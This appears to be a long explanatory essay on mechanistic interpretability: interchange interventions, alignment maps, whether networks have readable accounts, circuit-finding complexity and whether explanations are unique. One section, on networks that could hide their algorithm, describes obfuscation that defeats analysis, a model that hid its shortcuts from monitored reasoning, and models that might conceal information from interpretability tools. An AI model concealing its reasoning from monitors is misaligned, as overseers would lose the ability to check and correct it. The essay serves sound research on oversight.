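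Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). Without intervention, the network answers 6 for the base and 16 for the source. If it adds a and b first, its stored partial sum is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the 3 with the 9 during the base run should make it answer 9+3=12. If it adds b and c first, the partial sum from the source is 12, and the swap should give 1+12=13. The swap therefore distinguishes the two algorithms, even though they give the same answer to every ordinary sum.

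If the network still outputs 6, the swapped activations made no difference to this sum. If it outputs 16, they probably held the full total or all three numbers. An output of 13 is ambiguous, because a network that adds a and c first would also output 11+2=13. A second source input separates all three algorithms.

| Partial sum the network stores | Predicted answer, source (4, 5, 7) | Predicted answer, source (4, 8, 7) |
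|---|---|---|
| a+b | 12 | 15 |
| b+c | 13 | 16 |
| a+c | 13 | 13 |

Analysts therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, which they call interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of base inputs bₖ and source inputs sₖ,

IIA = (1/n) Σₖ 1[N(bₖ ← sₖ) = A(bₖ ← sₖ)].

N(bₖ ← sₖ) is the network's answer to the base input after the swap, and A(bₖ ← sₖ) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, so if they agree in 90 of 100 tests, the IIA is 0.9. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this proportion as a way to quantify the degree of abstraction. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calls it a graded measure of faithfulness, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

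A score below 1 doesn't always count against an account. Suppose a network handles the equality task correctly except for one pair of different inputs, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. But Geiger and colleagues think the simpler algorithm without it may explain more, since it lets an analyst say that the network gave the wrong answer because it misrepresented that pair.

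An interchange intervention could also test whether Haiku carried the 1. The school method has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 36+59 and 0 for 31+52. If Haiku used that method, some of its activations should represent the carry, and copying them from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 95 to 85. The analyst would first have to find those activations.

### Variables spread over many neurons

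Trained networks often don't represent each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment by Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others (2024) on a network trained to do the equality task. The experimenters couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the activation space so that each new axis was a weighted combination of neurons.

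A function that redescribes activations in this way is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible because the analyst applies it, swaps the part that holds the variable, and then applies its inverse to get activations the network can continue from.

Analysts rarely know the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by adjusting a candidate rotation step by step until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm would give. The analyst then measures IIA on swaps that weren't used in the search. Because the search picks the mapping that makes the algorithm fit best, a good fit means little if the choice of mapping is too free, as with Putnam's rock.

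### What unrestricted maps can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
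3. In every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption plays the same role as Chalmers's input memory. Suppose a network adds b and c first, and an analyst wants to show that it adds a and b first. Because the activations differ for every set of three numbers, an alignment map can in effect look up which numbers the network received and label the activations with a+b. When the analyst swaps in the 9 from the source, the map only has to turn the mixture back into activations that lead to the answer 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, so the analyst can succeed however the network actually adds the numbers.

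The theorem implies that an unrestricted map can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. It doesn't imply that a network that adds also multiplies, because the outputs would differ. But an analyst of Haiku's arithmetic wants to know which algorithm Haiku uses to add, and with an unrestricted map, the swap from 95 to 85 could succeed whether or not Haiku carries.

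Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice, because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it. They compared linear alignment maps with more flexible ones made from small reversible neural networks. On the equality task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier layers. An analyst would normally take this drop as a clue to where the network keeps its intermediate results. The flexible maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so their scores no longer showed this difference between layers. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80 percent.

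The next experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to master the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores from the start.

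The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task. The most likely explanation for their scores is that the alignment map does the task instead. The map is itself a neural network, and the search trains it on examples of the output that each swap should produce.

Flexible maps didn't always succeed. When the candidate algorithm copied the first input into an intermediate variable, every kind of map scored around 50 percent, roughly the same as guessing on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the network's activations seem to contain the first input.

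### The case for linear maps

The theorem no longer applies if analysts allow only linear maps, such as rotations. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. If they don't, analysts will miss variables that the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists this hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses.

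The way networks compute gives some reason to believe that they store information along directions. Neurons add up weighted inputs, so the next layer can immediately use information that lies along a direction, whereas information in a more tangled form needs further processing. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists have a similar rule of thumb, and list many studies that located variables with linear maps in tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment and board games. But these studies assumed linearity, so they are weak evidence that networks store nothing in other ways.

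Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in small recurrent networks that they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activation, and its position in the pattern's magnitude. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each its own axis. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, but this is only mildly reassuring because most researchers have searched with linear tools.

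Sutter and colleagues found some support for linear maps in their results. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would expect if the map reveals what the model has learned. They admit that they can't formalize this intuition. But linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps may learn part of the task themselves.

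Analysts therefore face what the paper's title calls a dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables, while flexible ones may find variables that the network doesn't use, and researchers haven't agreed on how to balance these risks. They had a similar debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations, and never settled how complex a probe should be.

### Predicting new cases

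Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but think it concerns implementation more than explanation. In their definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and they would permit every map. Even a contrived map gives an analyst control over the network, since each change to the algorithm's variables corresponds to some change in the network with a predictable result. But they don't think every true claim of implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, rather than to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs.

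A contrived map is unlikely to help predict a network's behavior on new inputs. Suppose a network compares shapes and faces by computing "same" or "different" for each pair. If an analyst has found the activations the network uses for "same", those activations should also indicate a match between two arrows. A map that only stores the right label for each shape and face has no label for arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

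One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. They trained a flexible map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with other names, and the IIA was low. An algorithm that keeps track of who gave the mango should work for any names, so the map had probably memorized facts about particular ones. The earlier high scores also came from examples the map had not seen in training, so ordinary held-out examples are not a strict enough test. The test examples also have to differ from the training examples in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm.

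Testing on new cases gives analysts a reason to prefer one map over another without assuming that networks store information linearly. It also partly answers Searle, because the analyst assigns the labels but doesn't control whether predictions based on them come true. However, the result depends on which new cases the analyst tries. Testing may also leave more than one candidate, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms with perfect scores in one tiny network, even without using flexible maps.

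## Whether every network has an account that people can read

Testing on new cases can help analysts choose between accounts, but they first need an account to test. In a sense, every network comes with one. Its weights and the rules for combining them are an exact algorithm, and it is obvious which part of the network carries out each step. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that the forward pass is as good a program for a network's behavior as one could hope for, yet researchers don't consider it enough for understanding the network. Reading GPT-3's 175 billion weights at one per second without a break would take about 5,500 years, and the reader might still not know how the model adds.

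Analysts want a better account than this. It should be short, and a person should be able to work out its predictions fairly easily. It should also make few errors on a stated range of inputs, which analysts can measure as the share of interchange interventions whose results it predicts incorrectly. Analysts can trade these aims against each other. An account of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers covers only 8,100 pairs, so it can be far shorter than an account of everything Haiku does. Analysts can shorten it further by leaving out exceptions and accepting some errors.

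A short account of a network can also be exact without helping people understand it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus the random seed that fixes every chance event in training, determines all of AlphaZero's weights. But anyone using this program to find out why AlphaZero prefers a certain move would have to run the whole training again.

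### Existence, findability and readability

A network can lack a useful account because no short one exists, because nobody can find it, or because nobody can follow it.

Suppose a network has memorized a long table of yes-or-no answers chosen by coin toss. If the table has N entries, there are 2ᴺ possible tables. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. For a typical random table, even an account that may be wrong on one entry in ten needs about 53 percent of the full length, so more research would not find a shorter one.

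This network still has a short, true description, which is that it looks up its answers in a random table. How it does the lookup may also be easy to describe. But the table's contents have no description shorter than the table itself, so the short account can't predict any particular answer. ARC's essay makes the same distinction for strings of random digits. Their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them, is close to the maximum, but "it's random" covers everything important about them.

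A second network might produce answers that look just as random by computing a pseudorandom function, a short program that combines each input with a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Someone who knows the key can write a complete account in a page or two. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, someone who sees only inputs and outputs has no efficient way to tell the function from a random table, and trying every key would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. An analyst with the weights has an advantage, because a straightforward implementation stores the key somewhere in them. The account becomes impossible to find in practice only if the key is also hard to extract from the weights.

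A network might instead run a short algorithm that analysts can locate, but whose steps depend on concepts people don't have. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in 2016, when AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game of its Go match against Lee Sedol. They think AlphaGo may have chosen the move because of some general pattern on the board that people don't yet understand. Whether someone can read an account of such an algorithm depends on what they already know. A toddler wouldn't understand "the number ends in 6", and most adults couldn't follow a grandmaster's notes on a chess position. Teaching people the missing concepts might make this kind of account readable, which it couldn't do for the random table.

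### The argument from training

Random tables are artificial, and there are reasons to expect better of networks that people train for useful tasks. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from a company that builds interpretability tools, defends the hope that frontier models can be understandable. It argues that models seem to settle on concise representations, and that researchers have complete access to them. The part of this case that concerns the existence of readable accounts needs three premises:

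1. Training rewards rules that generalize to new inputs.
2. Rules that generalize are compact.
3. People can learn compact rules.

Training directly rewards accurate predictions on the training data, which a network can achieve by memorizing as well as by learning rules. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that standard image-recognition networks could learn randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule. Language models train on far more text than they could store word for word, which favors learning rules, but they also need facts that no rule supplies. When Haiku predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*, it reuses a general feature for adding a 6 and a 9, but it must have memorized that volume 1 appeared in 1960. A complete account of a language model would therefore contain very long lists of facts, even if all the model's rules were simple.

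Learning theory connects generalization with compactness, though in the wrong direction for this argument. Suppose a rule gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of inputs. Its chance of fitting m randomly drawn examples is then less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. Since there are fewer than 2ᵇ rules with descriptions shorter than b bits, the chance that any bad rule this short fits all the examples is less than

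2ᵇ(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The chance that any rule under 100 bits with an error rate of at least 10 percent fits 1,000 random examples is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A short rule that fits many examples will therefore almost certainly work on new ones. But the argument depends on the converse, that a rule that works on new examples must be short. This doesn't follow, because a complete table of correct sums also works on every new sum, and it is long.

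A rule can also be compact relative to its network and still be too large to read. A rule a thousandth the size of GPT-3 would contain 175 million numbers. We therefore have to look inside networks for evidence that they learn rules compact enough to read. Researchers have worked out the algorithms of some small networks, and Goodfire reports that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. These findings are encouraging, but people tend to look for structure they already know how to recognize and to publish when they find it. Some researchers studying how language models do arithmetic have found large collections of rules of thumb rather than a single method.

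The least tested part of the argument is that people can learn the compact rules. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this hope explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behavior of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The paper leaves defining the class and proving the claim to future work, but argues that interpretability researchers should consider working on something else if even the weak version is false. Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behavior people will eventually be able to explain.

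### The no-coincidence principle

ARC has a different reason for thinking that explanations of networks exist, even if nobody can read them. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, mathematicians believed, without a proof, that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, because unequal frequencies would be a huge coincidence and there was no sign of a reason for one. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would, so on this view something about its structure must explain the difference.

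The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits. These are arrangements of logic gates, not parts of neural networks, and a reversible one always gives different outputs for different inputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

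To see how unlikely this is, treat the outputs as random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. One would expect about 2ⁿ such cases, and the chance of none at all is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n is 10, there are about a million inputs and about a thousand expected cases, and the chance that there are none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a logic circuit that flips every bit has the property. The explanation for this coincidence is obvious, since the circuit turns all the final zeros into ones.

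ARC conjectures that whenever a logic circuit has the property, there is evidence for it that can be checked quickly. Under the conjecture, a fast checker receives the circuit and a piece of advice whose length is at most polynomial in the circuit's size. For every circuit with the property, some advice convinces the checker, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does. ARC describes this as a much weaker version of NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that would follow if 99 percent became 100 percent. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false. The weaker version lets the checker accept good evidence instead of a proof, so it will sometimes be wrong.

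The principle has to exclude coincidences that are bound to happen somewhere. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explains that 10 bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance of coming true, about 10 should come true for no reason. He would give up the conjecture if its property turned out not to be rare among random logic circuits.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC suspects that, if true, it is unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, a forum post, shows that under an additional plausible assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. This makes the conjecture more consequential, but no more likely to be true. ARC has also made little progress in using the idea. *A Mike's-Eye View* says there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this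 type we fully understand", and that continued failure to work out toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

More of the recent progress concerns networks with random weights. ARC now conjectures that, for any type of network, an algorithm that works from the weights can estimate the network's average behavior at least as well as running it on random inputs. For simple multilayer networks, ARC has an algorithm that often does much better. But random networks have learned nothing, so this success doesn't show that there is an explanation for the structure that training adds.

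Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't give analysts a readable account, because it would establish that suitable advice exists without providing a fast way to find it. ARC thinks the advice needn't be much longer than the description of the logic circuit, but for a large model that could still mean an explanation about as long as the weights. ARC is looking for explanations that computers can use, not ones that people can understand, because it doesn't consider it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to people. A computer could use such an explanation to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic.

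### What Rice's theorem does not rule out

Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as whether it ever answers "yes". Unless all programs have a given property of this kind or none do, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can understand programs in general, and hence networks.

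Rice's theorem limits methods that have to work for every program, including ones that may run forever. Analysts may still be able to understand many individual programs, as software engineers do daily. A single forward pass always finishes after a number of steps fixed in advance. And since a model accepts only a limited length of text, there are finitely many prompts, so an analyst could in principle settle any question about its answers by trying them all. This is infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives around 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. But the obstacle is then the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem doesn't address. The theorem becomes relevant again for a model that can write and reread notes without limit, because such a system could run any program.

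Rice's theorem also concerns what a program computes rather than how, so it does not apply to whether a network carries digits when it adds. Some questions about internal steps are undecidable as well, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a given line, but those results too depend on programs with no bound on their running time.

### The cost of finding circuits

For finite networks, complexity theory is more informative. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with network size. They worked with multilayer perceptrons, which are also components of transformers.

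One question Adolfi and colleagues studied is whether a network contains a small sufficient circuit, meaning a subset of at most k neurons that gives the network's answer even when the analyst removes all the others. The size limit is needed because the whole network is always a sufficient circuit. Finding a small one may require searching an enormous number of subsets, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰. They proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a single input. Unless P = NP, which few complexity theorists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

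Finding a circuit that works for all inputs belongs to a class of problems that theorists consider even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit can require going through every input. Many of these problems remain hard when the analyst holds some feature of the network constant, such as its depth, or accepts an approximate answer.

A more modest goal is achievable. For a single input, an analyst can start with the whole network, remove neurons in any order, and stop just before the answer changes. The remaining neurons are enough to produce the answer, and the analyst knows that at least one of them is needed, because removing it would change the answer. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal and show that they are easy to find, though they may be much larger than the smallest sufficient circuit.

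All these hardness results are about the worst case. Theorists prove them by constructing networks in which finding the circuit would solve another hard problem, and nobody has shown that training produces such networks. Hard problems are often manageable in the cases people care about. Engineers routinely check chip designs by solving logic problems with very many variables, although such problems are NP-hard in general. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted their 75 circuits from small language models without any guarantee of finding the smallest, and a readable account only needs a circuit that is small enough for people to follow.

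Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases, either. For now, the hardness results are mainly a reason not to expect a method that is fast, always succeeds and comes with a guarantee for every network.

### Networks that could hide their algorithm

The strongest argument that some algorithms are beyond recovery comes from program obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals little about how. Software companies do a weak version of this by scrambling names and tangling the order of steps. Cryptographers want a guarantee, called indistinguishability obfuscation, that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient analyst can tell which of them the scrambled code came from. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe this is possible.

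One program can add two-digit numbers by carrying, and another by combining an estimate with a final digit. If someone pads the programs to the same size, obfuscates one, and builds a network that runs the result, an analyst with every weight still couldn't tell which program the network was built from. Interventions wouldn't help, because changing an activation and rerunning the network is another efficient computation on the code. ARC calls standard analysis of such networks "hopeless in the worst case".

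Ordinary training probably doesn't produce anything so well hidden. Obfuscation takes deliberate construction, and the known methods make programs vastly larger and slower, while a network trained to predict text has little capacity to spare. Training on examples alone also can't produce a network that computes a pseudorandom function. If it could, the network's predictions on new inputs would provide an efficient way to tell the function from a random table, and the function wouldn't be pseudorandom. Someone who already had the key would have to build the network, or the training set would have to reveal the key.

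Training that rewards concealment may make a network harder to read. In the Google run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less often while its solutions showed more signs of them. If developers put the same pressure on what interpretability tools find in the activations, a model might learn to keep some information where the tools would miss it. This would be far weaker than cryptographic obfuscation but might still mislead analysts.

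ARC proposes monitoring the network during training instead of taking it apart afterward. An overseer would record each new structure as the network learns it, before later training could obscure it. *A Mike's-Eye View* holds that such monitoring is necessary for analysis to withstand a network that works against it, but also calls this part of the agenda half-baked. ARC doesn't yet have a good way to recognize new structure or record it.

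### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts, because programs play it better than any person and players have centuries of concepts to compare with. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer of 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that the test doesn't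 detect.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unfamiliar ones. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one it had considered, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v in the activations that scored higher on the preferred line at every step t:

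minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for all t.

Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, favors directions that involve few neurons. Each direction found this way was a candidate concept.

Many candidates were ordinary ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, then tested it on new positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Next they checked whether a concept was easier to reconstruct from the activations for AlphaZero's own games than from those for grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

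The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but received no name or explanation for any concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
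|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn weakens the protection around Black's king, which lets White give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead, even though the detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of four puzzles on it before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

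Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. The grandmasters may have improved because the examples prompted them to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. They did run such a comparison with the computer student, which improved much less when it trained on random positions. Since the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn, the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

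The more serious limitation for a recovered account is that nobody wrote the concepts down. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as AlphaZero's student did. The researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that it may not be clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A player can learn to find the right moves without being able to state the rule, so the result is better evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts than that they can read an account of them.

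### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think part of the difficulty is vocabulary. When researchers find a neuron that responds to positive and negative reviews and label it "sentiment", they encourage people to assume it works like the human concept. A new word would remind people that it may not. It would also have a useful level of detail, since words stay in use only if they apply in many situations and still convey something. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete map of a network's circuits to the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has not by itself enabled biologists to understand the worm.

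Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything, if the description is long enough. But they argue that houses would be hard to talk about if people had to define one each time, and that people couldn't build words like "houseboat". They also accept that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. People still need to learn what the word means, and will probably manage this only if the concept is close enough to what they already know.

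Their experiment gave Gemma, an open model from Google, a new word for the kind of response it rates highly. Gemma wrote several responses to each of many requests and scored them. The researchers then added the word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, so that asking for a response with this quality made the high-scoring responses more likely than the low-scoring ones. After this training, Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to responses requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. The gap is modest, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. But the training never paired the word with "not", and a request for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, which Gemma often scores lowest.

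In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma what such words meant. They trained new words for seven simple qualities, such as brevity, flattery and giving wrong answers, then replaced each word in a prompt with Gemma's own description of it. On average, the words moved the model's behavior 92 percent of the way to that of the training examples, and Gemma's longer descriptions moved it 83 percent. The descriptions were less reliable for some words. For one that made the model use "like" more often, the figure was 103 percent with the word and 32 percent with the description.

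A description can also have the intended effect on a model but mislead a person. The researchers trained Gemma to give single-sentence answers when a prompt used a new word, and Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for that word. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never been trained on the new word, shrank from a median of 37 sentences to 4. A person who read that a feature in Gemma stood for "lack" would expect answers with something missing, and probably wouldn't think of short ones.

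## Whether only one account fits

Even when a network has an account that people can read, a second account can pass the same tests. If the two disagree about how the network reached its answer, finding one doesn't establish what the network did. Researchers have looked for this problem by checking whether separate recovery attempts produce the same account, and by listing every possible account of a very small network and counting how many pass.

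### Agreement between analysts, methods and runs

Recovery can be consistent in three senses: different analysts reach the same account, different methods do, or repeated runs of one method do.

The best-known disagreement between analysts concerns small networks that are given two ways of reordering, say, five objects and have to predict the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and in effect multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it relies on families of reorderings called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then identified structure that both groups had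 missed and proposed an account that partly unifies the two. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a reason to set up an auditing system, because both accounts had passed peer review and each turned out to be partly correct.

Analysts can also disagree when they use the same tool. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran one circuit-finding library on GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, with 15,840 combinations of settings that a competent analyst might choose. In the task, Kristi gives a mango to somebody and the model should continue with "Juana". Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behavior depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many parts. Two circuits picked at random led to different statements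 73 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behavior in early layers, and the next most common (28 percent) in late ones.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements still differed 27 percent of the time, versus 38 percent for random sets of connections. The circuits contained some information about where the behavior was located, but not enough for two analysts to reliably agree.

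Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether changing the method or the prompts changes the circuit found. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two variants of the same method with slightly different settings returned circuits of 17 and 28 connections. The circuits had only four connections in common, although each gave the full model's answer on about 80 percent of inputs. The researchers also kept the method fixed and repeatedly resampled the prompts. Across three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared an average of 56 percent of all the connections that appeared in either.

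Méloux and colleagues warn that this instability doesn't prove that several accounts are equally good. The circuits found may vary because the estimates behind them are noisy, which more data or better methods could fix. They may also vary because the network contains several circuits that do the job, in which case more data wouldn't remove the variation.

Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted their 75 circuits using words of different frequencies. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections common to most frequencies recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Two of them got the same examples right barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's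 kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One-third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about half the time, so many of them probably don't capture a mechanism at all. However, kappa was also below 0.05 among the largest circuits, which were right about 95 percent of the time but failed on different examples.

### Two ways to compute XOR

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Similarly, a recovered account is identifiable if it passes the accepted tests and every incompatible account fails them. Two accounts are incompatible if they attribute different steps to the network and neither is a rewording or a more detailed version of the other. "It added the numbers" and "it estimated the total and looked up the final digit" are compatible, because the second only adds detail about how the network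 did the addition.

The logical function XOR shows how two accounts can be incompatible and still agree on every answer. XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it, which can be called "not both", is

(a or b) and not (a and b).

Another, "one alone", is

(a and not b) or (b and not a).

| a, b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
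|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Not-both uses the second and third columns, and one-alone uses the fourth and fifth. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values in not-both are 1, and the second cancels the first. In one-alone, both are 0, so no cancellation is needed.

The two algorithms differ in more than wording, because neither one's intermediate values determine the other's. Not-both has the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas one-alone has different values for them. One-alone has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), whereas not-both has different ones.

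In some networks, the activations show that only one account fits. Suppose the only neurons between a network's input and output are two that both output zero when the inputs match, like the pair in Geiger and colleagues' equality network. Both neurons are then zero for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no labeling of their activations can make "a and b" false in the first case and true in the second. The network therefore can't be running not-both. But if a network has more neurons than it needs, its activations may fit both algorithms.

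### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues measured how many explanations can fit one network. They trained multilayer perceptrons on logical functions such as XOR and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. An exhaustive search removes the noise that makes results on larger models hard to interpret, so any extra explanations must come from the network and the tests.

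The researchers compared two strategies that analysts use. One is to find the circuit, then work out which logical step each of its neurons performs. The other is to choose a candidate algorithm, then look for activations that behave as its variables under interchange interventions.

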